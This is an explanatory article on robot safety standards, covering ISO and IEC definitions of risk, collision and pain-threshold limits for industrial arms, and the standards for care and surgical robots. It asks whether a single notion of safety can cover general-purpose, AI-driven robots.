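# Can one definition of safety cover general-purpose robots?

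## Robot safety standards and the general-purpose robot

A robot safety standard is a technical document, written by a committee, that sets out how to design a robot and judge its remaining risks so that the people around it do not get hurt. Most international ones come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Standards are voluntary in themselves, but manufacturers have legal reasons to follow them. In the European Union, a machine that conforms to a standard on the Commission's official list is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

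Committees have mostly written safety standards for one kind of robot at a time. Industrial arms, surgical robots, care robots and self-driving vehicles each have their own definition of "safe", and each definition depends on the designer knowing in advance roughly what the machine will do and where. The designer of a general-purpose robot lacks that knowledge, because the robot takes open-ended instructions and acts across many tasks and places. Roboticists have begun to ask whether one definition of safety could cover such a robot.

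### What the standards mean by "safe"

The shared vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, a manual for people who draft standards that covers products in general. *Safety aspects* defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, so the more familiar "freedom from unacceptable risk" means the same thing. Neither phrase means the absence of danger, a popular reading that the guide calls a misunderstanding. It recommends writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

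The definition builds on several simpler terms. Harm is injury or damage. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a blade. A hazardous situation exposes someone to the hazard, as when a hand is within reach of the blade. An event, such as the grip slipping or the hand moving, may then lead to harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A knife in a locked drawer is a hazard, but it poses almost no risk while nobody can reach it.

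ISO/IEC break the likelihood down further. It depends on exposure to the hazard, on the occurrence of the hazardous event, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm:

risk = f(severity, probability of harm)

probability of harm = g(exposure, hazardous event, possibility of avoidance)

The guide contains no formula for either f or g.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), known as ISO 12100 and the basis for the other machine safety standards, keeps this chain but narrows it. Guide 51 counts damage to property and the environment as harm, while ISO 12100 counts only physical injury or damage to health and excludes domestic animals, property and the environment from its scope. The difference hardly matters for a factory press, but a robot carrying groceries past a sleeping dog could injure the dog or damage property, so whether much of what could go wrong counts as a safety matter depends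 on the definition.

This definition of safety depends on what counts as "tolerable". ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", so the threshold can differ between places and change over time. They also note that an employer can train staff, impose procedures and require protective equipment, while a household might do none of this.

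Standards bodies still disagree about the term. ISO is revising ISO 12100, and two drafts have been voted down. A third is now out, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a regularly updated article by the machinery-safety software firm IBF Solutions. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the start of the third draft's twelve-week ballot, so the 2010 edition remains in force. In the slides *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), French officials objected that the second draft's definition of tolerable risk was "too vague and subjective" for Europe, and that manufacturers might take the accompanying diagram as permission to accept risks they could have reduced.

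The main question is when a designer may stop reducing risk. One rule allows stopping once the risk is low enough for society, while a stricter rule requires the designer to continue as long as another practicable measure would help. The rules differ when the risk is already low enough but a cheap improvement could reduce it further. France reads European machinery law as requiring that improvement. IBF Solutions reports that the third draft keeps the disputed diagram unchanged.

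### Risk assessment, step by step

ISO 12100 has the designer take five steps in a fixed order: determine the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, evaluate whether it needs reducing, and reduce it. The designer repeats the process until the remaining risk is low enough. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the second of the two failed drafts, describes each step in detail. The draft has no force as a standard, but its main steps are the same as those in the 2010 edition.

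Determining the limits means writing down what the machine is for, how long it should last and who will be near it, including operators, trainees, children and visitors who know nothing about the machine. The limits also include the machine's range of movement, the room that people need around it, the properties of the material it processes, and whether it works indoors or outdoors, in wet or dry conditions.

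At this point the designer also decides which uses to take responsibility for. Intended use is use that follows the instructions supplied with the machine. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, the user may take the easiest way to do a task, lose concentration, or be a young child. The 2025 draft excludes misuse that is illegal or that nobody could readily predict.

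The designer then looks for hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from transport to scrapping, and in every task that a person performs on or near it, such as setting it up, feeding it, clearing a jam or cleaning it. The search covers both normal operation and malfunctions caused by a software error, a disturbed power supply or a damaged floor. The draft adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" to these causes.

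For each hazardous situation, the designer then estimates the risk. Severity ranges from slight injury through serious injury to death, and the estimate has to include the worst harm that could realistically occur, even if it is improbable. Exposure depends on how often people enter the danger zone and how long they stay. Their chance of avoiding harm depends on their skill, how suddenly the danger arises and whether they can get out of the way. ISO accept in the draft that many applications allow only a qualitative estimate, and caution that a clean accident record is not evidence of low risk.

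Evaluation means deciding whether the risk needs to be reduced. The designer may compare the machine with a similar one that already meets its own standard, provided that the uses, hazards and conditions are comparable. The draft uses band saws to show the limits of this comparison. A designer who compares a saw for meat with a saw for wood still has to assess the risks that come with the different material.

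Risk reduction follows a strict order of preference. The designer first tries to remove the hazard or reduce it through the design itself, for example by limiting the force, mass or speed of moving parts. Guards and protective devices come next, such as a gate that stops the machine when it opens. Warnings and instructions come last. ISO justifies this order by citing experience that measures built into the machine tend to stay effective, whereas guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow the manual.

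All of this depends on the first step, because a designer cannot list the hazards of a task that nobody has specified, or estimate exposure without knowing who will be near the robot.

### Three tiers of standards

ISO 12100 is a type-A standard, which gives basic concepts and principles for all machinery. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety (such as safety distances or surface temperature) or one type of safeguard (such as two-hand controls) across many machines. Type-C standards contain detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines. Where a type-C standard departs from a type-A or type-B standard, ISO gives the type-C standard precedence.

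Robot standards within this system, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots, are type C because their requirements depend on what a particular group of robots does and who is near them. (Surgical robots and road vehicles come under separate families of standards.) A type-C standard sets a scope, lists the significant hazards, and specifies protective measures and how to verify them. Experts who know the machine have, in effect, already done much of the risk assessment for everyone.

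Type-C standards can benefit a manufacturer considerably. Under the procedure in ISO's 2025 draft, the manufacturer looks for a matching type-C standard, then checks that its scope covers the machine and that its list of hazards covers those the machine presents. If both hold, the manufacturer can apply the prescribed measures without estimating and evaluating those hazards individually. Anything the standard doesn't cover needs the full process. If the machine has no type-C standard, the manufacturer goes back to ISO 12100 and uses type-B standards for help. This arrangement suits specialist robots, which their makers build and assess for one task or a narrow family of tasks.

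### The general-purpose robot

ISO's definition of a machine requires that its parts be joined together "for a specific application", a phrase that fits a general-purpose robot badly. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, a position paper by Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), defines a "generalist robot" as an embodied AI system that receives a task instruction, for example in ordinary language, along with input from several kinds of sensor, and acts on the world. The tasks it gives as examples range from cooking and laundry to car repair and the care of a sick relative. The paper's definition doesn't depend on the robot's shape, so an arm bolted to a table could qualify, while a humanoid that only moves crates would not.

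Such robots rely on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. In one common design, developers take a network already trained on text and pictures from the internet and train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, each with a written description. When the robot is running, software divides each camera image into small patches and the instruction into fragments of words, and converts both into lists of numbers. Processing them together lets the network connect the words "red mug" with the part of the image where the mug is. The network then outputs the next short movement, specifying how far to shift and turn the hand and whether to close the gripper. A conventional controller translates this into motor commands, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second. The design does not need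 a list of permitted tasks, and the robot may attempt an instruction that none of its developers thought of.

The limits of a general-purpose robot are hard to write down. If intended use is whatever the instructions allow, a maker who sells a robot that does what its owner asks has allowed nearly every use. The maker could instead publish a narrow manual and assess the robot only for the uses it describes. On paper the robot would then be a specialist, and an owner who asked it for something else would be misusing it in a way the maker could easily foresee.

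### The workshop question and four meanings of "unify"

*Rethinking What It Means to be "Safe" for Generalist Robots* (Bahety, Nakamura, Nishimura and colleagues, 2026) announced a workshop for 13 July 2026 at Robotics: Science and Systems, an academic conference. The discussion themes included whether researchers can "unify differing 'specialist' notions of safety" for generalist robots and which assumptions a formal definition should make.

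In the organisers' opening example, a robot should understand that it must not break an egg while shopping but has to break one to make an omelette. Its grip and the crack of the shell could be identical in both places. Breaking an egg in the shop damages property, which is harm under Guide 51 but out of scope under ISO 12100, whereas breaking one into a pan is ordinary cooking. The organisers conclude that enforcing constraints is not enough for safety unless the robot also reasons about context, intent and human expectations. The example alone supports only the narrower claim that no fixed rule about eggs works in both places, though a rule that took the place and the task as inputs might work.

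The organisers add a second case, in which the robot moves a knife across the counter near the user's hand. The knife touches nobody, but some users would find the movement too risky, so the organisers count a user's own risk tolerance as part of the context. This departs from Guide 51, where tolerable risk depends on the values of society.

"Unify" could mean at least four different things here, and it is possible to want one of them and reject the rest.

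One definition could mean one wording, and the standards are already close to that. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, differs slightly by specifying risk "to the outside" from the equipment under consideration. But two engineers can accept the same wording and still disagree about the knife, because the wording doesn't say which risks are tolerable.

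One definition of safety could mean a single numerical measure, such as expected injuries per thousand hours of operation, weighted by severity. Such a measure would fit the definition of risk. But someone would have to find the data, which ISO considers unavailable for many machines, and decide how to weigh different harms, such as a fright and a cut finger, against each other.

A single definition of safety could mean the same maximum speed, maximum force and minimum distance from people wherever the robot is. Inspectors could test such limits easily. But a limit on grip force low enough to protect every egg in a shop would also prevent the robot from cracking eggs to make an omelette.

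Or it could mean one procedure that yields different limits for each use. ISO 12100 is a procedure of this kind, which people carry out at their desks before the machine reaches its user. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, try something similar in software, once for every command. They take the chain from hazard to hazardous situation to harm and call a command c safe in a scene E for a user u when the robot, while carrying it out, never enters a hazardous situation that is foreseeable for that combination:

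Safe(c, E, u) holds if no state the robot passes through is an instance of any situation in HS(c, E, u).

The formula stays the same from room to room, but HS, the set of foreseeable hazardous situations, changes. A language model proposes the hazards, first from the command alone, then with the scene added, then with the system's information about the user. The system then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it, or defer to a person when something critical is unknown. Obi and colleagues do not claim a universal notion of safety. The word "foreseeable" is the weak point because the set leaves out any hazard that the language model fails to propose.

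### A knife in three rooms

Differences between kinds of robot are easier to see when each robot makes the same movement. Suppose a robot arm carries a sharp blade past a person's hand at 25 centimetres per second, 20 centimetres away.

In a factory, a robot arm trims meat at a fixed station, and a trained worker reaches in to clear a jam. The designer knew the blade, the product and the floor plan, and could foresee the jam.

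In an operating theatre, the arm brings the blade to a patient whom the machine is meant to cut. The patient is under anaesthetic and cannot avoid any hazard. A surgeon is in charge, and the other staff are trained.

When someone asks a robot to help with dinner in a home kitchen, the hand on the counter may be the cook's or a child's, and either could move without warning. Nobody there has been trained to work with the robot. The cook may not mind the robot's blade at all, or may find it intolerable even at twice the distance. The maker assessed the robot without knowing the cook or the kitchen.

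## Industrial arms: from fences to limits on contact, 1980s to 2025

Factory arms had safety standards long before other robots did. The American standard R15.06 appeared in 1986 and the first edition of ISO 10218 in 1992, and both relied mainly on keeping people away from a moving arm. Later editions let people and arms share a space if the arm either keeps a minimum distance or cannot hit anyone too hard.

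### Fences, interlocks and stops

An ordinary industrial arm repeats a programmed path and, as Murashov and colleagues point out, does not sense its surroundings. A fence protects people without requiring the robot to sense them. The designer works out how far the arm, its tool and the part in its grip can reach, and puts the fence outside that range. The gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the arm when someone opens the gate. Where workers load parts often, a light curtain, which is a row of light beams, can replace a stretch of fence. The arm stops when a person interrupts a beam. The curtain has to be far enough from the arm that the arm stops before the person reaches it.

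Some work has to happen inside the fence, such as teaching the arm a new path. The person inside holds an enabling device, a three-position switch that allows movement only in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard in a panic stops the arm. The arm also has to move slowly. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists a reduced-speed limit of 250 millimetres per second, the same speed as the blade in the three rooms.

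Keeping people safe by separating them from robots assumes that nobody needs to be within reach during normal work and that a stopped robot is harmless. The second assumption usually holds for an arm bolted to the floor, but a robot that balances actively may fall over when it stops.

### What the accident records contain

In July 1984 the operator of an American die-casting system entered the robot's cell, the guarded area around the robot and its machinery, without shutting off the power, and was killed. CDC (1985), the US public health agency, concluded that the barrier was probably less effective at preventing deliberate entry than accidental entry. The operator and the other workers seemed not to have recognised that the back of the moving robot could trap someone against a fixed pole in the cell. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing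 plant employee*, called this the first publicly documented robot death in the United States, although there had been an earlier one in 1979, when an arm that retrieved parts in a car plant struck a worker and kept working for another 30 minutes before anyone found the body.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) mentions the 1979 case and counts later deaths. Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "cobot", then read each match. He confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 cases, and in 32 of the 41 it made contact with the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The records describe the maintenance task in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of the 17 the worker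 was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

So a fence protects people who have no reason to go inside, but many of those who died had a reason to. Only about a quarter of the descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain, so the records cannot show how often a fence failed and how often a worker bypassed it.

The total is uncertain too. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, about 50% more deaths over a shorter period. Layne thinks his search probably missed cases because it relied on a short list of words and some descriptions gave little detail. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* adds that there is no standard code for robot injuries, which makes it hard to establish how often they happen.

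Layne counted seven to nine deaths in the United States in each period of five or six years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Work near robots may have become safer, but these figures can't confirm it, because they compare American deaths with global installations and nobody recorded how many hours people spent near the machines. Most of the deaths also seem to involve traditional industrial robots, so the figures are poor evidence about arms that work without a fence.

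### Keeping a distance without a fence

ISO introduced collaborative operation, in which a person and a powered robot share a workspace, in the 2006 edition of ISO 10218 and developed it in the 2011 edition. It published the detailed numbers in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which ISO can issue before a subject is ready for a full standard.

It offered four modes, which *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the arm stays powered but does not move while someone is in the shared space. In hand guiding, a person steers the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving arm at a distance from people, and power and force limiting allows it to touch them within limits.

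For speed and separation monitoring, sensors track where people are, and the robot has to slow down or stop before the gap falls below a protective distance:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_p is the protective separation distance.
- S_h is how far the person can move towards the robot before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot travels during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
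- S_s is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is how far a body part, such as an outstretched hand, can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the margins for error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system does not measure how fast people move, the designer assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

Suppose that the arm with the blade, moving at 0.25 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake at a constant rate. A person walking towards it covers 64 centimetres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm covers 2.5 centimetres while reacting and just under 4 while braking. Even with perfect sensors, the protective distance is about 70 centimetres, so an arm 20 centimetres from someone's hand should already have stopped.

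Nearly all of that distance comes from the person's movement, so slowing the arm hardly shortens it, though faster brakes would. The rule works like a fence that moves with the robot, so the designer no longer has to decide in advance where people may stand. It still depends on the sensors detecting everyone and on nobody approaching faster than the designer assumed, as a running child could. It also rules out any job in which the robot works right beside someone or hands them something while moving.

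### Limits on force and pressure

Power and force limiting is designed for the possibility that the arm will hit someone. The arm has to be moving slowly enough before contact, because stopping it once it detects contact is not enough. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that early systems of this kind reacted too slowly to do much about the first spike of force.

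Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit step by step from a simple model of the collision. A robot of effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a stationary body part of effective mass m_H. Effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision, so it usually differs from what a scale would show. A spring of stiffness k between the two represents skin and flesh.

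On contact the spring compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up. Compression peaks when both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). The pair has less kinetic energy at that moment than the robot had before the collision. The difference is ½ μ v², where

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

is called the reduced mass. In the model this energy has all gone into the spring. A linear spring pressed with force F stores F² / 2k, so setting the two amounts equal and putting in the largest permitted force, F_max, gives the highest permitted speed:

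v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The speed is relative, so a person who walks into the arm uses up part of it.

ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits on force and pressure for each body region, and the designer has to respect whichever is stricter. A pressure limit can be converted to a force limit with F_max = A × p_max, where A is the area of contact and p_max is the highest permitted pressure. The specification also gives a rule of thumb for the robot's effective mass, m_R = M/2 + m_L, where M is the total mass of the moving parts and m_L is the mass of the load.

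The limits also depend on how long the contact lasts. A quasi-static contact is slow and sustained, as when a robot arm presses a person's hand against a table. A transient contact is a knock lasting less than half a second, after which the person can recoil. People tolerate a brief load better, so the transient limits are at least twice the quasi-static ones.

### The pain experiments behind the limits

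ISO chose the onset of pain as the threshold because pain comes well before injury and because good data on slight injuries hardly existed. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) funded the main experiment, at the University of Mainz. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises the study, which finished in 2014. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. At each of 29 points on the body, a machine pressed a small probe against the skin with steadily rising force until the person felt pain. A film on the probe recorded the peak pressure.

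Thresholds varied widely. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 9 and 26 newtons. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, and the same percentiles were 35 and 102 newtons. Most of the variation came from differences between people. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age mattered little within the range tested. The researchers saw only 16 small bruises, in ten people, across 12,047 measurements. DGUV considers the thresholds a safe limit for clamping healthy people.

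DGUV also warns that the results do not readily transfer to sick people. The study included no children and nobody over 66. That sample is defensible for a factory, where the people near the arm are adults fit enough to work. But it leaves out many of the people a robot might bump into in a home, and a frail person might break a bone at a force that a metalworker would find only unpleasant.

The Mainz team measured only slow pressing with a small probe, so the committee had to take its limits for blunt contact from the existing literature. Researchers at Fraunhofer IFF, a German applied research institute, later tried to replace these preliminary values. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes their tests on 112 working-age volunteers at 28 body points. A medical examination had first screened out anyone with a relevant condition.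 For clamping, the team used a hand-cranked press that the volunteer could release with a switch. For impacts, they swung a pendulum weighing up to 20 kilograms at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense up. The doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so the team estimated that limit from measurements at the temple.

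Their impact limits for blunt contact were between 1.1 and 2.7 times the clamping limits, depending on the body point. Where the ratio is 1.1, doubling an accurate clamping limit to set the impact limit permits an impact that hurts more than the designer intended. Pain thresholds also differed between men and women at some points, so a limit that suits a mostly male workforce may be too high for a mostly female one.

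The Fraunhofer team set its proposed limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, following the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066. At that load, three quarters of the group would already feel slight pain, so a limit based on pain thresholds is less strict than it sounds. It still leaves a margin before injury. The team cites early findings, also from healthy adults, that bruising or swelling from blunt contact starts at about three times the load at which pain does.

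### A chest, a hand and a knife

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 20 kilograms hits a person's chest, which has an effective mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 newtons per metre) and a transient force limit of 280 newtons. The reduced mass, μ, is 20 × 40 / 60, or 13.3 kilograms. With k as the stiffness in newtons per metre, the square root of μk is 577, so the top speed is 280 / 577, or about 0.48 metres per second. If the person's back is against a wall, the chest cannot recoil and behaves as though its mass were infinite. The reduced mass then rises to the arm's full 20 kilograms, and the permitted speed falls to 0.40 metres per second.

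The difference is much larger for a hand. ISO/TS 15066 gives it an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and the same 280-newton limit. The same arm may hit a free hand at up to 1.34 metres per second, because the hand is light and is knocked aside. If the hand is resting against something solid, the speed limit falls to 0.23 metres per second.

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) show in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* that the specification is unclear about which speed applies to a short blow against a trapped hand. One passage defines transient contact by whether the person can recoil, while another adds how briefly the force acts. If an arm hits a trapped hand and springs back at once, the contact does not properly fit either the transient or the quasi-static category. For one commercial arm, the UR10e, the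 two readings led to test speeds of 1.25 and 0.28 metres per second.

Kirschner and colleagues then measured the forces from four commercial arms with a device that imitates the stiffness of a body part. They skipped the hand tests at the higher speeds because they expected forces above the device's 500-newton limit. The formula was unreliable even at the lower speeds. It predicted that a Techman arm would produce 280 newtons on the hand, but the arm produced 427, while several measurements for the back were more than 100 newtons below the prediction. An arm's posture changes how much of its mass takes part in a collision, and the rule of thumb for m_R ignores posture. A more detailed mass model, which the team could apply to only one of the arms, did not fix the problem.

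The team therefore recommends measuring the force instead of calculating it, which takes time. They needed about 52 minutes to find an acceptable speed for one contact point and one body part. At that rate, testing three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours after even a minor change to the cell.

With a knife, the pressure limit determines the permitted speed. Suppose that two centimetres of the edge touch the chest and that the edge is a hundredth of a millimetre wide, which gives a contact area of 0.002 square centimetres. A pressure limit of 300 newtons per square centimetre, chosen here for illustration, then permits a force of 0.6 newtons. Dividing that by the same 577 gives about one millimetre per second, and at that speed the arm would need more than three minutes to cross the 20 centimetres to the hand.

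Even this figure makes the method look better than it is. The method models flesh as a spring, which can represent pressing but not cutting. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and tells designers to avoid sharp contact altogether. If the arm is holding a knife, the designer has to cover the blade or go back to separating the robot from people, even though the arm itself hasn't changed.

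### Collaboration as a property of the application

From about the time of the 2011 edition, manufacturers sold light arms with rounded edges and force sensing as "collaborative robots", or cobots. The label suggested that a buyer could safely put one next to a worker without doing anything more. Zanella and colleagues regard that belief as a risk in itself, because it leads people to neglect other safeguards.

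ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which came out after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. In Part 2, ISO (2025) states that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. An application consists of the robot, its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery. The same kind of work can carry very different risks depending on the payload, which ISO illustrates with a small hot metal bolt and a large box of paper tissues.

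Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, where the 2011 edition had only a few. A safety function is a control function that reduces risk, such as stopping the robot when a gate opens. Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223, according to the trade site Rocking Robots, partly because it absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. The separation rule is now in a normative annex, which makes it a requirement, while the limits on contact are in an informative annex and serve as guidance. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO carried these limits over unchanged, although the Fraunhofer team had described the values as mostly preliminary.

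Tying safety to the application makes sense in a factory, where the installer can list the body parts the arm could hit and measure the contact forces before anyone starts work.

A general-purpose robot has no fixed application to validate. When its owner asks it to put away the shopping and then slice an onion, the workpiece, the tool and the program all change. Under a literal reading of ISO's definition, each instruction is a new application. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that testing a small change takes about five hours, so ten new tasks a day would need more than 50 hours of testing.

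The maker could instead validate the worst case once, for the heaviest and sharpest object the robot might pick up. The arm would then have to do every task at the slow speed set for a knife, unless the maker forbade it to hold knives. Or the robot could adjust its limits to whatever it is holding, moving faster with a sponge than with a blade. That would preserve both the formula and the robot's usefulness, but a robot that mistook a knife for a spatula would apply the wrong limit, so someone would have to show that it recognises a blade as reliably as an interlock detects an open gate.

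ISO intended the 2025 edition for workplaces, not homes. It restricts the series to workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access and the people allowed in are working adults. The series excludes consumer products, medical uses and service robots that the public can approach. For an arm on a mobile base, Part 2 leaves out the hazards of the base's movement. It also leaves out hazards from processing food, so it only partly covers the meat-trimming arm. Care robots fall under ISO 13482 instead, and they often work with kinds of people the Mainz experiment did not test.

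## Surgical and care robots: one working group, two standards, 2006 to 2026

Some robots have to touch people to be useful. An exoskeleton grips its wearer's legs, and a surgical robot cuts its patient. In October 2006 an ISO working group began writing safety rules for robots outside industry. Its work led to one standard for care robots and, through later groups, to separate standards for medical robots.

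### How the work split

The group, called WG 7, began with personal care robots, and ISO published the resulting standard, ISO 13482, in 2014. Meanwhile, its members recognised that medical devices using robotic technology would probably need rules too. According to the introduction to the surgical standard, IEC 80601-2-77 (IEC, 2023), a study group with experts from nine countries began studying medical robots in October 2009, and its work led to a joint group with IEC's committee for medical electrical equipment. Another joint group began work on surgical robots in April 2015, and the first edition of the surgical standard appeared in 2019.

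The first joint group set out to identify the hazards that a medical robot adds to those of ordinary medical equipment, according to a delegate's blog post, *ISO/IEC for a standard on medical robots* (2012). IEC already had a large series of standards for that equipment, IEC 60601, which covers hazards from electric shock to confusing controls.

IEC's introduction gives the order of events but doesn't explain why care robots and medical robots were kept apart. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) does. Chinzei led the surgical project, but he wrote in a personal capacity and worked from the draft standard. The experts saw in 2006 that medical robots could use some of the same protective measures as care robots, but concluded that medical robots needed their own standards because they also have to meet safety requirements for medical devices. Most countries also regulate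 a surgical robot as medical electrical equipment, not as a robot.

Chinzei lists several ways medical robots differ from other robots. Patients have no safety training, are often vulnerable, and cannot move out of the way under anaesthetic. Staff are trained, so warnings and instructions may work better on them than on the public, but they are not robotics engineers. Some hazards, such as infection, radiation and small electric currents, are invisible. Most importantly, surgical robots work inside the body, where otherwise harmless events can kill. Other safety standards set electrical limits on the order of 10 volts, while IEC 60601-1, the general standard in the medical series, limits leakage currents to thousandths or millionths of an ampere.

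The surgical group even dropped the word "robot". In 2017 the draft's title still referred to "medical robots for surgery" (IEC, 2017). One problem was that the earlier joint group had defined a medical robot as having a degree of autonomy, and some surgical systems have none. Regulators also objected that the word implied the machine was performing the operation. The group settled on "robotically assisted surgical equipment" and agreed that a surgeon keeps some level of control or supervision.

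### Care robots and intended contact

ISO (2014) wrote ISO 13482 for three types of robot. A mobile servant robot moves around and does tasks such as carrying objects. A physical assistant robot supports or strengthens its user's movements, and iTeh's *Robots and robotic devices* notes that this type includes both wearable and non-wearable devices. A person carrier robot transports people. The standard excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour, toys, flying robots, industrial robots and medical devices.

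ISO 13482 allows for users of any age or capability, dropping the industrial assumption that everyone near the robot is a working adult. Where appropriate, it also counts injury to domestic animals and damage to property as harm. Injuring a pet dog is therefore a safety problem under ISO 13482, although ISO 12100 does not cover harm to domestic animals.

Safety measures that keep people away from the machine cannot work for an exoskeleton, which has to hold its wearer. ISO therefore allowed contact and let designers use other measures, such as slowing the robot near people. Designers still follow the risk assessment in ISO 12100, but they have to separate the contact a robot needs to do its job from unwanted contact. For an exoskeleton, needed contact includes hours of pressure from a strap, and unwanted contact includes a motor bending the knee too far. On a person carrier, an abrupt stop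 that protects a pedestrian may throw the passenger off.

ISO gave little guidance on how hard a robot may bump into someone. In the standard's scope, it warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed as of February 2014. The Mainz pain study finished later that year, and its oldest volunteer was 66. The maker of a servant robot for frail people could therefore allow contact but had no agreed force limit to follow.

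The three types helped designers because each had its own list of significant hazards. They fit a general-purpose robot less well. A robot that fetches someone a glass of water is a mobile servant, but it becomes something like a physical assistant when it helps that person out of a chair. According to BSI's *ISO/PWI 13482*, ISO later set out to revise the standard, partly because the first edition did not adequately cover the requirements specific to each type.

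Whether a robot counts as medical also depends on its purpose. EVS's *prEN IEC 80601-2-78:2026* (2026), a draft standard for medical robots that address patients' movement functions, leaves feeding robots, robotic hoists and robotic beds to ISO 13482. A home robot that feeds soup to someone recovering from a stroke would be a care robot under that draft. If it then guided the person's arm through exercises to restore movement, it would probably need the medical standard, even with the same motors, sensors and user.

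### Basic safety and essential performance

IEC 60601-1 divides the safety of medical equipment into two parts. Basic safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused directly by physical hazards, such as shock, heat or moving parts, in normal use and when a single fault occurs. This resembles the industrial notion of safety. Essential performance is a clinical function whose loss or degradation beyond limits the manufacturer specifies would create an unacceptable risk.

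A ventilator shows why medical equipment needs more than basic safety. If it stops pumping, it does not shock, burn or crush anyone, so it may still satisfy basic safety, but the patient suffocates. Unlike a stopped factory press, which costs its owner money, a stopped ventilator can kill, so makers of medical equipment have to treat such a failure as a safety matter.

The surgical standard, which the Slovenian institute SIST (2021) adopted without changes, adds two requirements of this kind. Degradation of the information the surgeon needs for the operation must not create an unacceptable risk, and neither must degradation of control over the instrument's motion. Chinzei describes the two as halves of a loop in which the equipment carries information about the patient to the surgeon and turns the surgeon's commands into movement.

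If an instrument moves at 2 centimetres per second and the camera image reaches the surgeon half a second late, the tip is a centimetre beyond where the surgeon sees it, which could be on the far side of a blood vessel. The arm has no mechanical fault and is carrying out every command. A collision limit would not catch the problem, because the instrument is moving slowly and touching the kind of tissue it is supposed to touch.

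The acceptable delay or error depends on the procedure. A system that mills bone for an implant needs a different kind of precision from one that holds a camera. Chinzei notes that the standard contains no methods for testing accuracy or repeatability, so a manufacturer has to decide what the operation requires and then show that the equipment provides it. A manufacturer can do this when it knows the operation. For a general-purpose robot, it would have to decide for every chore which failures to perform could hurt someone, such as letting go of a person halfway down the stairs, and which are harmless, such as dropping a sock.

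Surgical robots vary, but their standard is based on some shared traits. PMDA's *IEC 80601-2-77 Ed.1*, a summary from Japan's medical regulator, lists two. The robots position and manipulate things precisely, and hospitals use them together with other medical equipment such as lasers and endoscopes. The standard covers only instruments that enter the body, which excludes robotic microscopes and robots that deliver radiation through the skin.

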